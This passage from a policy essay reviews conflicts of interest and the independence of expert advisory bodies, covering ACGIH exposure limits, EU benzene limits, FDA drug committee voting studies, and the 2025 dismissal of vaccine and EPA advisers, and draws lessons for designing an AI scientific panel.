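Unpublished evidence is not necessarily false, and without it the committee would often have had very little evidence at all. Before 1971 there was no general federal regulation of workplace hazards, state agencies were short of staff, and university researchers relied on companies for funding and access to workplaces. Stokinger himself called the industry's contribution of data "pathetic". The UN's AI panel now similarly depends on developers' evidence. The American arrangement was so weak because the companies chose what to send and nobody outside the committee could check it.

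### Did the limits track health?

An influential committee might still have set safe limits. Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, tested this against studies that the association itself had cited. From the 1976 documentation, they collected the studies of people that reported both exposure levels and how many people were affected, which covered 158 groups and 70 substances. For 1986, they looked only for exposures at or below the limit and found 72 groups and 29 substances.

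| | 1976 limits | 1986 limits |
|---|---|---|
| People affected at or below the limit | 17% | 14% |
| Variation in the share affected that exposure, relative to the limit, accounts for | 0.5% | 17% |
| Variation in the limits that the exposures in the cited studies account for | 26% | 61% |

About one person in six or seven was affected at or below the limit. If the limits marked the point at which harm begins, only a small share of people would have been affected below them, and a clearly larger share above them. The limits followed the exposures reported in the studies much more closely than they followed the harm. Roach and Rappaport concluded that the limits probably reflected what the committee thought industry could achieve.

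The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Researchers study very toxic substances at low concentrations and milder ones at high concentrations, so limits and exposures would tend to rise together even if the committee cared only about health. The 1986 exercise strengthened that pattern by including only exposures at or below the limit. The groups were also small, typically around ten people, and the effects ranged from a sore throat to bone changes.

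Roach and Rappaport also compared 28 of the 1976 limits directly with the studies cited for them, and this evidence is harder to dismiss. They found that 21 of the limits were above levels at which those studies had reported adverse effects. For instance, the committee recommended a limit of 0.1 ppm for chlorine dioxide to prevent irritation and possible bronchitis, but the cited factory study had found slight bronchitis in 7 of 12 workers exposed to less than that.

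This evidence does not prove that company consultants caused the leniency. Stokinger worked for the government, yet in 1969 he wrote that the limits "are industry's values", and he argued against large safety factors because they led to "wasteful over-engineering". A committee led by someone with that outlook might have chosen achievable limits even if no company employees had taken part. By Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, the vinyl chloride file is much better evidence than the correlations because it records an industry objection followed by a delay.

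The committee also has defenders. Paustenbach, Cowan and Sahmel (2011), in *The History and Biological Basis of Occupational Exposure Limits for Chemical Agents*, credit exposure limits with protecting millions of people from serious harm, and consider the early committees' methods reasonable for a time when toxicology was a new field. They also report that 38% of the limits set through 1968 were based on industrial experience. Imperfect limits were very likely better than none, but presenting them as thresholds of safety was a mistake because it made a compromise look like a finding about health.

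### The association's reply and its later rules

Roach and Rappaport quote two of the committee's chairmen defending its work in 1988. Ernest Mastromatteo, the chairman at the time, described the limits as health-based recommendations drawn from published science, which is hard to reconcile with the 15 limits that had no published basis. Stokinger, a former chairman, said that in more than 40 years there had been no serious health effects where exposures stayed at or below the limits, which is hard to reconcile with the cited studies. In March of that year, ACGIH's board approved the *TLV/BEI Policy Statement* (1988), in which ACGIH objected to people using the limits without a hygienist's judgement or treating them like regulatory standards. The warning was fair, but the 1968 limits had by then been federal law for well over a decade.

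The association then rewrote the documentation to cite only published work. Castleman and Ziem objected that it had removed the company references without reviewing the limits that depended on them, and so had concealed the companies' influence instead of ending it. For 85% of the substances whose documentation it revised in 1991, nobody had scrutinised the limit itself in the previous five years.

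More substantial rules followed in September 2000. ACGIH's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2000), modelled on the practice of the US National Academy of Sciences, requires members and consultants to disclose jobs, consultancies, investments, grants and expert testimony. A member with a conflict may have to withdraw from a matter or, in serious cases, resign. The completed disclosure forms stay confidential.

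Under ACGIH's *Scientific Committees Operations Manual* (2024), more than half of a committee's members must come from academia or government, and everyone serves in a personal capacity. Consultants have no vote and attend only at the chair's invitation. The committee must answer every public comment in writing.

The manual does not fully settle how to treat experts with conflicts. It bars people with a "significant level of conflict" from membership, but elsewhere it advises that a member with significant conflicts over one substance need not withdraw entirely, because that member may know a great deal about it. The committee decides by consensus how serious a conflict is. The rules are much stricter than those of the 1970s, but outsiders cannot tell how well they work because meetings are closed and minutes are confidential.

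### Two stages in the European Union

The EU deals with the problem by giving the science and the bargaining to different bodies. When the European Commission wants a new limit for a carcinogen at work, it first asks the European Chemicals Agency for a scientific opinion. Agency staff review the evidence, publish a draft report and invite comments. The agency's Risk Assessment Committee then recommends a limit on health grounds, without weighing the cost to industry. National governments nominate the committee's members, and the agency's management board appoints them. Industry and union bodies can send observers and submit data, but they don't vote or write the draft.

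The opinion then goes to the Advisory Committee on Safety and Health at Work, which has one government, one union and one employer member from each EU country. The committee considers whether workplaces can meet the limit and how soon. The Commission assesses the costs and benefits and proposes a limit, which becomes law once the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on it.

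Benzene, which is found in petrol and causes leukaemia, went through both stages after the Commission asked for an opinion in 2017, when the legal limit was 1 ppm.

| Date | Step | Limit for benzene |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Risk Assessment Committee's opinion | 0.05 ppm |
| 2019 | Tripartite committee's opinion | 0.2 ppm, after an interim 0.5 ppm |
| September 2020 | Commission's proposal | The same |
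| March 2022 | Directive 2022/431 adopted | The same |
| April 2024 | Interim limit takes effect | 0.5 ppm |
| April 2026 | Final limit takes effect | 0.2 ppm |

The scientists concluded that benzene causes cancer by damaging chromosomes, that this damage has a threshold, and that no significant cancer risk would remain at 0.05 ppm. The final limit is 0.2 ppm, four times as high. Separating the scientific opinion from the decision on the limit protected the opinion, even though the law did not follow it. Anyone can compare the two figures and ask employers, unions and governments to justify the difference. The American committee had to use one figure for both the safe level and the achievable one, so nobody could tell how much safety it had given up to make the limit achievable.

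The line between the stages is less clear for carcinogens with no safe dose. The scientific committee can only estimate how many extra cancers each level of exposure would cause, and the people in the second stage have to decide how many are acceptable. Many questions about AI are likely to be of this kind. A scientific panel might estimate how much a model raises the chance of a successful biological attack, but it has no special authority to decide what increase society should tolerate.

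Separating scientists from the firms also does not, by itself, give them the evidence they need. EU chemicals law helps by requiring companies to register safety data on substances they make or import in quantities of a tonne or more a year. Without a similar right to information, a scientific panel on AI would still depend on what the labs chose to provide, even if no lab employee took part in its work.

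The whole procedure is slow. Nine years passed between the Commission's request on benzene and the final limit, and for the first seven the law allowed 20 times the level the scientists eventually recommended. In AI, where open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, a testing threshold that took nine years would be useless. But the scientific opinion took only about a year, and legislation and the transition period took most of the rest.

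The American committee was also slow, even though it combined the two stages. It first proposed a benzene limit of 10 ppm in 1968 and adopted it in 1977. OSHA, by contrast, limited vinyl chloride within months of learning about the deaths, because it had the legal power to act. An AI panel could publish its scientific opinion as soon as the opinion was ready, and a regulator with emergency powers could likewise set a provisional threshold while the bargaining went on.

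## Financial ties and votes on US drug advisory committees

The history of workplace chemical limits shows that company scientists can shape official advice, but not how often advisers with financial ties reach different judgements from those without. US drug advisory committees provide better evidence on this because their members declare their ties and vote in public on particular products.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine may go on sale in the US, consults more than 30 committees of outside experts, often on whether to approve a new drug. The FDA doesn't have to follow their advice, but *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, a study of the years 2010 to 2021, found that it usually did. When the two disagreed, the FDA was more likely than the committee to favour approval.

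### How the FDA chooses and screens advisers

The FDA's system is a form of ministerial appointment. According to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), the agency generally publishes an open call for nominations, but the health secretary, the assistant secretary for health and the FDA commissioner can also appoint members directly. Standing members serve for up to four years. The FDA adds temporary members for particular meetings. In an earlier GAO review of 83 meetings from 2004 and 2006, temporary members made up 42% of participants. Officials therefore pick a good part of the panel when they already know which product it will judge.

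Standing members are generally special government employees, so the criminal law on conflicts of interest applies to them. Before a meeting, they complete a confidential form about investments, jobs, consultancies, grants and other interests related to the topic, including those of a spouse or dependent child. The form covers only the past 12 months of speaking fees and expert witness work. FDA officials told GAO that they rely on what members declare and do not check other sources, which they consider unreliable or not directly relevant.

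A member with a conflict must stay out of the meeting unless the FDA grants a waiver. The FDA can grant one if the interest is so small that it is unlikely to affect the member's work, or if the need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict. In January 2025, one member took part in a meeting on an injection for leg pain while owning $25,000 to $50,000 of shares in two competing firms. The FDA judged the member's expertise necessary and noted that the shares made up less than 5% of the member's investments outside property.

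The FDA must publish each waiver at least 15 days before the meeting, with its reasons and the type and size of the interest. It can also authorise members to take part when they have ties that are not legal conflicts but could make a reasonable person doubt their impartiality, and it does not publish these authorisations. GAO counted 123 of them between the 2018 and 2024 fiscal years.

By law, drug committees also include a non-voting representative of the pharmaceutical industry. According to MedTech Dive, a trade publication, industry representatives are supposed to speak for their industry as a whole, not their own employer. Like other representative members, they are exempt from the financial conflict rules.

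Congress tightened the rules for the other members in 2007, after press reports of widespread conflicts of interest. Williams (2009), in *FDA Advisory Committee Conflict of Interest*, describes the main changes. The FDA had to recruit more actively through universities, medical societies and patient groups. Members could not take part in matters that affected their own or their immediate family's finances unless they received an exception, for instance because their expertise was essential. The law also required the FDA to cut the share of members with such exceptions each year by 5% of the 2007 level, for a total cut of 25% by 2012. Congress removed that limit on exceptions in 2012.

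### Do members with ties vote differently?

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined transcripts of 221 meetings held by 16 drug committees from 2001 to 2004. The study came from Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for fuller disclosure. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting adviser declared a conflict, and at 22%, more than half of the committee's members did. There were only 22 recusals, about 1% of members' appearances.

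Lurie and colleagues then recounted the votes on specific drugs without the advisers who had declared ties. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at 8 and stayed the same at 4. The overall result did not change at any meeting. The narrower margins are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because removing members from a committee that favours a drug usually shrinks the margin. If a committee votes 12 to 0 and three members with ties leave, the margin falls from 12 to 9, even though the vote was unanimous.

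Comparing individual votes within each meeting avoids that problem. In these comparisons, advisers with any tie were about 10% more likely than their colleagues to favour the drug. Oddly, it was ties to the drug's competitors that were associated with favourable votes. Ties to its own manufacturer had no clear effect, but only 11 meetings could be used to test this.

When a committee is closely divided, a few members with ties can still decide the result. In 2005, just after the study period, a committee considered the risks of three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. Advisers who had received consulting fees from one or more of the manufacturers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for advisers without conflicts. Without the advisers who had received fees, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

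Pham-Kanter (2014) analyzed far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She used a statistical model to estimate how a member's financial ties related to the odds of voting for the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A member who is equally likely to vote either way has odds of 1. An odds ratio of 1.49 multiplies those odds by 1.49, which raises the chance of a favourable vote from 50% to about 60%. The table applies her odds ratios to the same 50% starting point.

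| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Advisory board of the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

The effect in percentage points depends on how likely members without ties are to vote for a drug. If that chance were 80%, the last two figures would correspond to chances of 86% and 95%. The estimate for advisory boards is imprecise, and its reported p-value implies a plausible range of about 1.6 to 15 for the odds ratio.

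Ties to several rivals might partly cancel out because approval of one company's drug often takes sales from the others. A consultant paid by rival companies has no obvious financial reason to prefer either result, depends less on any one client and may want to keep a reputation for fairness with all of them. *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, the Milbank Memorial Fund's summary of the Pham-Kanter study it published, reports that members who had received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to support the sponsor than members with no ties.

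The evidence that ties to a sponsor and ties to its rival cancel out is fairly weak, though. The odds ratio for members with both kinds of tie was 1.16, which was not statistically distinguishable from 1. Judging by the published p-values, it was also not clearly different from the 1.49 for members with ties only to the sponsor. Pham-Kanter's data support the claim that sponsor-only members vote more favourably, but give much less support to the idea that adding ties to a rival removes this effect.

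The data also can't show that payments changed anyone's mind, because companies choose their own advisory boards and are likely to invite scientists who already think well of their products. This uncertainty matters a great deal when judging whether a particular member behaved badly. It matters less when choosing a panel, since a committee full of scientists who already thought well of the sponsor's products would also lean towards the sponsor.

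Other researchers' results vary with what they count as a tie. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a consistent but weak link between conflicts and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow definition. With a broader definition, members with ties were less likely to vote for approval. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on members' votes.

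The same review found a much stronger pattern among members of the public who testify at the meetings. Speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of testifying favourably. Lurie and colleagues recorded 47 cases in which a sponsor flew a speaker to a meeting.

Seats for patients and consumers don't necessarily balance this influence. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) studied 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022 in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*. At 38% of the meetings, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies, and at 11%, the group's donors included the sponsor. The FDA's form does not explicitly ask about these ties.

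### Payments after the vote

A declaration of interests made before a meeting cannot list money that arrives later. The journal *Science* (2018) used a federal database and disclosures in medical journals to look for such payments to 107 physicians who had voted on 28 drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2014. Over nearly four years, from 2013 to 2016, 40 of the physicians received more than $10,000 in personal payments or research support from the makers of those drugs or from competitors. Of these, 26 received more than $100,000 and seven more than $1 million.

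These sums don't show that companies were rewarding votes. Some of the money came from competitors, and some was research funding paid to institutions. Leading cardiologists also receive industry money whether or not they have served on a committee. A better test would compare advisers who voted for a drug with those who voted against it, or with similar doctors who never served.

Still, advisers can foresee that a good relationship with a company may lead to payments later, which one medical ethicist described to *Science* as "postponing your reward". The FDA's rules do little about this, since members must disclose a prospective employer but not payments they merely expect.

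*Science* also found older ties that the FDA had not announced. Of the 17 physicians who received the most money after serving, 11 had acknowledged support from competitors of a drug they reviewed, in journal articles from around the time of their service. Five of the 11 also had support from the drug's maker. The FDA had issued no waivers for these ties. The members may not have reported them, or officials may have known and considered them acceptable. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the disclosure forms are confidential. When *Science* requested the forms of two of these physicians, the FDA said it could not find them.

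One remedy is a cooling-off period after service. Some medical organisations already ask people who write treatment guidelines to avoid financial ties with affected companies for a time afterwards. David Kessler, a former FDA commissioner, told *Science* that a ban on later payments was worth discussing even if the government lost some experts as a result. The European Medicines Agency was stricter than the FDA about current ties. It disqualified advisers who had them, and it looked back at least three years for earlier ones. But in 2018 it had no rule on later payments either.

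### Does exclusion cost expertise?

Drug companies and the FDA want advice from many of the same people. *Conflicted Scientists* (McComas et al., 2005) calls this the "shared pool" dilemma. If nearly all the best specialists work with companies, a strict ban on financial ties will leave committee seats empty or fill them with people who know less.

The FDA hired consultants to test whether committee members with financial conflicts had more expertise. Their study, *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007), scored 124 standing members on their publications, years of experience and how often other researchers cited them. Members with waivers averaged 0.40 on the resulting index, compared with 0.31 for members without. The median conflict was worth $14,500, and members with larger conflicts were no more expert than those with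 smaller ones. This suggests the FDA could have excluded people with the largest conflicts without losing its most accomplished members.

Ackerley and colleagues also looked for replacements for 17 members who had waivers. They found 70 candidates with at least the average expertise of members with waivers, but concluded that many would need waivers too, and called the prospect of conflict-free panels "speculative". However, they did not ask any of the 70 whether they would serve. Their expertise index was also based on publication records, which are a crude measure of whether someone can evaluate a particular drug. Industry funding can help a researcher publish more, so the index partly measures an effect of the ties.

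Several public interest groups reanalysed the data and told the FDA it could easily find qualified experts without conflicts, according to FDAnews' *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (2007). Lurie and colleagues had already found that 7 of the 16 committees kept their conflict rates at or below 20%. The FDA's recruitment methods may have made experts look scarcer than they were. Officials told GAO for its earlier review that word of mouth worked best, but it produced a limited number of names. People in the same professional circles are also likely to have similar ties.

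Cooper and Golec found that after the 2007 law took effect, members' average expertise dropped sharply and members became more likely to vote for approval. If the law caused both changes, it reduced expertise without making the committees any tougher on drug companies. But a before-and-after comparison cannot fully separate the law's effect from other changes, such as a different mix of drugs under review.

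Golec and Cooper (2015) argued in an earlier study, *FDA Advisory Committees*, that excluding members with conflicts could lower the quality of advice. When the FDA went on to approve a drug, members with conflicts were around 40% less likely than others to have voted against it. The study used the FDA's final decision as a rough guide to the right answer, which is questionable because the agency hears the committee's advice before deciding and leans towards approval when they disagree. The institute that published the study relies partly on corporate donations and had a Pfizer lawyer on its board of overseers.

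The FDA now excludes committee members over potential conflicts more often than it grants them waivers. GAO lists 17 drug committees that invited members 2,566 times between June 2018 and the end of the 2024 fiscal year, leaving out meetings on opioids. Potential conflicts led to 123 recusals, and the FDA granted 51 waivers. The cancer drugs committee accounted for 57 of the recusals and 24 of the waivers. Across the agency, waivers never reached 4% of participants in any year from 2015 to 2024, even though the law no longer capped them. The FDA can evidently run committees with few waivers, but Golec and Cooper report that the head of its drug centre had complained of difficulty filling vacancies after the 2007 law.

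### The 2025 limit on company employees

In April 2025 the FDA announced that it would restrict employees of the companies it regulates from serving as official members of its advisory committees where the law allowed. They could still attend meetings and present their views. The FDA would allow rare exceptions, such as when the scientific expertise "is only available from an employee" of a regulated company. Commissioner Martin Makary said that having industry employees as members was "a cozy relationship that is concerning to many Americans".

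The announcement changed less than it seemed to. BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won’t ‘Move the Needle Much’* pointed out that company representatives did not vote and that a 1997 law requires industry involvement. The policy also did not address academics who consult for companies, the group whose votes Pham-Kanter had studied.

By March 2026 the FDA had still not told the public how it decides whether a voting member has a financial conflict. Congress required new guidance in 2012, and in 2019 the FDA withdrew its old guidance, a ten-step procedure, to update it. FDA officials told GAO in July 2025 that a draft was under review. The health department agreed with GAO's recommendations to set a timetable and publish the current method in the meantime.

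The FDA can also get advice without its formal committees, which it consulted less and less over the decade to 2021. In 2025 it held five meetings of "expert panels", which officials say are not subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Strict rules for one type of panel are of limited use if officials can take their questions to another. Conflict rules also don't protect advisers from the officials who appoint them, who can still dismiss them, as the health secretary did with the country's vaccine advisers in June 2025.

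### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson from the drug committees is that a panel should ask what kind of tie a candidate has, and with whom. A seat on one developer's advisory board deserves more suspicion than a single lecture fee. An AI panel should also ask who funds any advocacy group that nominates or employs a member, a question the FDA has largely neglected.

Financial ties to rival labs are less likely to cancel out in AI, because the labs mostly share an interest in lighter obligations. An expert who consults for three of them may have three reasons to oppose a testing rule. The ties are more likely to cancel out when a panel is judging one company's model, since delaying that model could help the others.

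Recusal is also harder when there are few developers. A cancer specialist with a tie to one drug company can sit out the meetings that affect that company and attend the rest. Much of an AI panel's work would concern all the leading labs at once, so a member with a large stake in one of them would have to withdraw from most of it.

Many lab employees hold shares in their company, and these can be worth far more than the interests that the FDA usually waives. Under the FDA rules that Lurie and colleagues described in 2006, an investment of more than $100,000 in an affected company, or more than 15% of a member's net worth, automatically excluded the member. Many AI researchers would fail that test. Leaving the lab would not remove the conflict if they kept their shares, so a cooling-off rule would also have to require them to sell.

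AI also lacks a comparable pool of academic specialists with access to the product. Drug advisers don't need to have worked for the manufacturer, because the company and FDA staff present the trial data to them, and university researchers and hospital doctors know how to interpret clinical trials. Academics who study AI generally don't get the same access to unreleased models or the labs' incident records. An AI panel that barred lab employees could therefore lose more knowledge than an FDA committee does under a similar ban, unless the AI panel had a legal right to the evidence.

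The FDA's 2025 exception for expertise that only a company employee has would be risky in AI because officials could invoke it for almost any question about an unreleased model. To keep such exceptions rare, a government could require officials to show that they had first looked for an outside expert and asked the lab for the documents. It could also require them to publish their reasons before the meeting, as the FDA must do for its waivers.

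Researchers could measure bias on the drug committees because members voted individually on named products and the FDA published the transcripts. A panel that issues only a joint report leaves no comparable record. If an AI panel published each member's votes on specific questions and declared ties, outsiders could eventually check whether members with ties to labs voted differently from the others.

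## US vaccine and environmental panels remade by their appointing officials

On 9 June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends how Americans should use vaccines. He gave conflicts of interest as a reason. Eight years earlier, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had given the same reason for barring scientists with EPA grants from advising the agency. Both men said they were making the advice more independent, but the changes also gave them more control over who provided it.

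The vaccine committee dates from 1964 and advises the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), who decides whether to adopt its recommendations. It has more influence than most advisory bodies because several laws refer to it by name. Once the CDC adopts a recommendation, health insurers must cover the vaccine at no cost to the patient. The committee also decides which vaccines a federal programme buys for children who might otherwise not receive them.

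### The dismissal and the new members

Kennedy wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* the same day that the dismissal was meant to restore public trust in vaccines, and he described the committee as a rubber stamp that had never recommended against one. As AJMC's *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees at Historic Lows* notes, he also objected that the Biden administration had appointed some members at the last minute. Members served staggered terms, and his department said that the new administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028 without removing all of them.

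He thought most of the members probably meant well but worked in a system whose incentives and assumptions favoured industry. This charge of cultural capture is a more serious argument than the figures he quoted about financial conflicts.

Kennedy announced the first replacements two days after the dismissal and appointed more in September 2025 and January 2026. The usual procedure took about two years, according to *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026), a federal judge's ruling in a lawsuit over the changes. Under that procedure, staff invited names from some 30 medical and public health organisations, among others. Applicants sent letters of recommendation and conflict-of-interest forms, which a steering committee reviewed. Kennedy's department published no call for candidates and ignored the panel's year-round application system. Because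 Kennedy had taken office only in February, the judge estimated that selecting the first members took less than four months.

Kennedy also removed representatives of medical societies from the working groups that review evidence and draft recommendations for the committee. He called their organisations "special interest groups".

### What changed

In June 2025 the new committee voted to end the use of thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, in flu vaccines. In September it stopped recommending routine Covid vaccination and left the choice to patients and their doctors. In December it voted 8 to 3 to do the same for hepatitis B vaccination, including the birth dose, for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus. The CDC adopted all three changes.

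An official who can choose advisers may still prefer to act without their advice. The largest change came on 5 January 2026, when the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommended for children from 17 to 11, citing practice in other countries. The committee had no role in that decision as a whole, although the supporting assessment cited two of its earlier votes. Kennedy had also ordered changes to Covid recommendations in May 2025 without consulting the old committee.

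### Were the old members conflicted?

Kennedy had said that 97% of the committee's members had conflicts of interest. *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees* (Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie, 2025) traces the figure to a congressional report from 2000 about a single vaccine. Think Global Health's *Transparency Misinterpreted* traces a related claim about omissions on members' disclosure forms to a 2009 audit of 2007 forms. That audit covered all of the CDC's advisory bodies, and an incomplete form does not show that the member who filed it had a conflict.

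Kanter and her colleagues did their own count, using a database of members' disclosures that Kennedy's department had created. The count covered 99 meetings at which the committee voted. The average share of members with a declared conflict fell from 42.8% in 2000 to 5.0% in 2024.

| Average share of voting members at a meeting | 2000–2007 | 2008–2015 | 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any declared conflict | 27.8% | 13.1% | 6.2% |
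| Research support | 17.1% | 12.6% | 4.9% |
| Consulting | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Shares, royalties or ownership | 4.4% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Recusals | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.1% |

A typical meeting in the last period had about 14 voting members, so 6.2% is less than one member per meeting. Most of the remaining conflicts involved research funding, not personal income. The recusal rules were also strict. According to CDC's *Conflicts of Interest Disclosures of ACIP Members*, a member with a conflict over one vaccine could not vote on that manufacturer's other products or on competing vaccines.

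The study counts only declared ties, so it would miss any that members concealed. The database also includes past relationships, which raises the figures, and the committee's definition of a conflict may have widened over time, which would raise them further. One of the researchers, Peter Lurie, also led the 2006 study that criticised conflicts on the FDA's drug committees, so he is unlikely to be downplaying the problem. He said in a university press release, quoted in CIDRAP's *Despite RFK Jr claims, conflicts of interest among federal vaccine advisers*, that Kennedy was right to consider conflicts important but wrong about how common they were.

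These figures are good evidence against the claim that the committee was full of people with financial conflicts, but they don't rule out cultural capture. Carpenter and Moss's tests would require Kennedy to show that the committee's advice had moved away from the public interest and that companies had deliberately helped to move it. A record of never opposing a vaccine is weak evidence of that, because the committee mostly considers products that the FDA has already found safe and effective. An official can also misuse accusations of shared outlook to justify dismissing almost any expert, because they can apply to nearly everyone in a field and no disclosure form can disprove them.

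### What the courts ruled

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 Judge Murphy suspended 13 of Kennedy's appointments, every vote the new committee had taken, and the January cut to the childhood vaccine schedule. The ruling was preliminary, based on his view that the groups were likely to win.

Murphy's ruling on membership rested on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires a committee's members to be fairly balanced in their viewpoints and for the work the committee has to do. The committee's charter, which Kennedy had signed, called for members with expertise in fields such as immunisation practice or vaccine research. Murphy found that at most six of the 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines. Those six included two who had joined after the groups filed their motion, and he assumed that they were qualified. Of the 13 members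 he assessed, four had such experience. The others included a psychiatrist, an emergency physician and a transplant surgeon, whose expertise in their own fields he did not question.

The government replied that all the members had advanced degrees and came from a wide range of clinical and research backgrounds. People disagree about what balance means, and someone who thinks vaccine specialists share a blind spot will want people from other fields on the committee. Murphy held that people without the relevant expertise could not represent the range of views among experts. He acknowledged that fuller evidence might show some members to be better qualified, but the government had relied on the short biographies on the committee's website. The case against the government was stronger because it had selected the members hurriedly and had not explained why it abandoned the usual procedure.

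Murphy suspended the January schedule because he concluded that the CDC could not change the schedule without involving the committee, which Congress had written into several health laws. The government had argued that courts could not review such decisions. In response to a question from Murphy, its lawyer said this would be true even if the secretary recommended a shot that gave people measles.

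Murphy did not restore the 17 dismissed members, and he declined to choose which of the new ones could stay. The ruling removed nearly every member, so the committee could no longer meet. The CDC then announced the renewal of the committee's charter too late. The charter lapsed, and the agency had to re-establish the committee in May, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

The government appealed only the suspension of the 13 members, leaving the rest of the ruling in place. Raymond (2026) reports in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* that some appeal judges had doubts about that part of the order at a hearing on 6 October. The chief judge said Murphy had not explained what legally justified blocking the appointees. The government's lawyer said the committee could not get back to work because a court might block any new members too. By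 then it had cancelled two meetings.

The committee's future was still unsettled in November. IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026), published by one of the groups that sued, quotes former CDC director Rochelle Walensky on pending decisions, including whether to recommend an extra early dose of measles vaccine during an outbreak. Medical societies have published their own recommendations, but these don't have the same consequences for insurance. Walensky also said a new charter in June 2026 had narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines and put more emphasis on other ways of preventing disease. Kennedy's department is taking nominations for new members until 31 December.

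### The EPA's ban on its own grant holders

In October 2017, EPA head Scott Pruitt issued a directive barring anyone who received an EPA research grant from serving on the agency's advisory committees. He argued that scientists who depended on the agency for funding could not advise it independently. Members who held grants had to give up either the grant or the seat.

Pruitt's argument had some merit, because a researcher who hopes for another grant may hesitate to tell the agency that its evidence is poor, or may favour a larger role for the agency. But the EPA awarded its grants by competition and already had rules for individual conflicts. The directive required university scientists with EPA grants to leave, but it exempted people whose grants went to state, tribal and local governments and placed no new restriction on people who worked for the industries the EPA regulated. The share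 of academics on the EPA's Science Advisory Board fell, and more members came from industry, consultancies and state governments.

Scientists and environmental groups challenged the directive in several courts. In February 2020 a federal court in New York ruled that the EPA had not adequately explained why it was abandoning its long-standing practice of letting grant holders serve. An appeals court in Washington reached a similar conclusion in April, and the agency dropped the directive that summer. Both courts objected to the EPA's reasoning but did not rule that an agency could never adopt such a ban.

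A third ruling, in March 2020, mattered more for later cases. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler*, the federal appeals court in Boston held that judges could review whether an agency's committees were fairly balanced. Murphy relied on that decision six years later, quoting the court's statement that the law requires agencies "to avoid inappropriate influences by both the appointing authority and any special interest".

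Later administrations still dismissed EPA advisers despite the rulings. In 2021 President Biden's EPA head dismissed every member of the Science Advisory Board and the clean air committee, saying he wanted to restore the panels' scientific integrity. In January 2025 the Trump administration also dismissed the members of both panels. Each new administration could say the previous one had chosen its advisers badly, and by then neither panel had much claim to political independence.

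### Who decides what a conflict is

Pruitt counted public grants as a conflict of interest and left industry ties under the existing rules. Kennedy emphasised industry money but also treated medical societies as special interests. Each definition removed many experienced people, and neither man had to show that any of them had given bad advice.

The same choice will arise for AI panels. A rule against lab employees and shareholders would exclude many of the engineers who know the systems best. A rule against anyone who accepts free computing time or early access from a lab would exclude many academics who test models. A government that dislikes warnings about AI could instead exclude anyone with grants from charities concerned with AI risk, and end up with a less worried panel. All three rules concern ties that could plausibly affect someone's judgement. A founding law should therefore define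 conflicts in advance and apply the same test to money from companies, charities and the government.

### Which protections held

| Protection | Vaccine committee | EPA panels |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed or staggered terms | Failed: Kennedy dismissed everyone mid-term | Failed in 2021 and 2025 |
| Removal only for cause | Absent | Absent |
| Published criteria | Did not prevent the appointments, but helped the court to judge them | Past practice on grants helped defeat the directive |
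| Outside nominators | Failed: Kennedy could ignore them | Failed: nominations did not bind the agency |
| Court review | Suspended the new members and their votes after nine months | Ended the directive after more than two years |

Staggered terms are meant to stop one administration from choosing a whole panel at once, but they cannot do this if an official may dismiss members at any time. They may even have encouraged the dismissal of the vaccine committee, since Kennedy's department gave as a reason that the administration would otherwise have had to wait until 2028 to appoint a majority of its members.

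Members of the vaccine committee and the EPA panels had no protection from dismissal without cause, so these cases show what can happen without that protection but not how well it works. The rules for Britain's Low Pay Commission limit the grounds for removing members, although one ground is the minister's opinion that a member is unfit. Such limits face a constitutional difficulty in the United States. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the appointment of a different health panel, whose recommendations oblige insurers to pay for treatments, partly because the health secretary could remove its members at will. Congress would probably find it easier to protect members from removal if their panel only gives advice.

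Published criteria didn't stop Kennedy, but they were still useful because the court could compare his appointees with a standard his own department had set. Officials can rewrite such criteria, though criteria written into a statute would be harder to change. In December 2025 the government repealed the general requirement for agencies to prepare a membership balance plan. Murphy could still use the vaccine committee's existing plan, but a new panel may not have one.

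Outside nominators gave no protection because the health secretary could choose someone else. Germany's minimum wage law gives more protection, since the government must appoint from the federations' nominees. If it dismissed a union member, it would still have to accept another union nominee.

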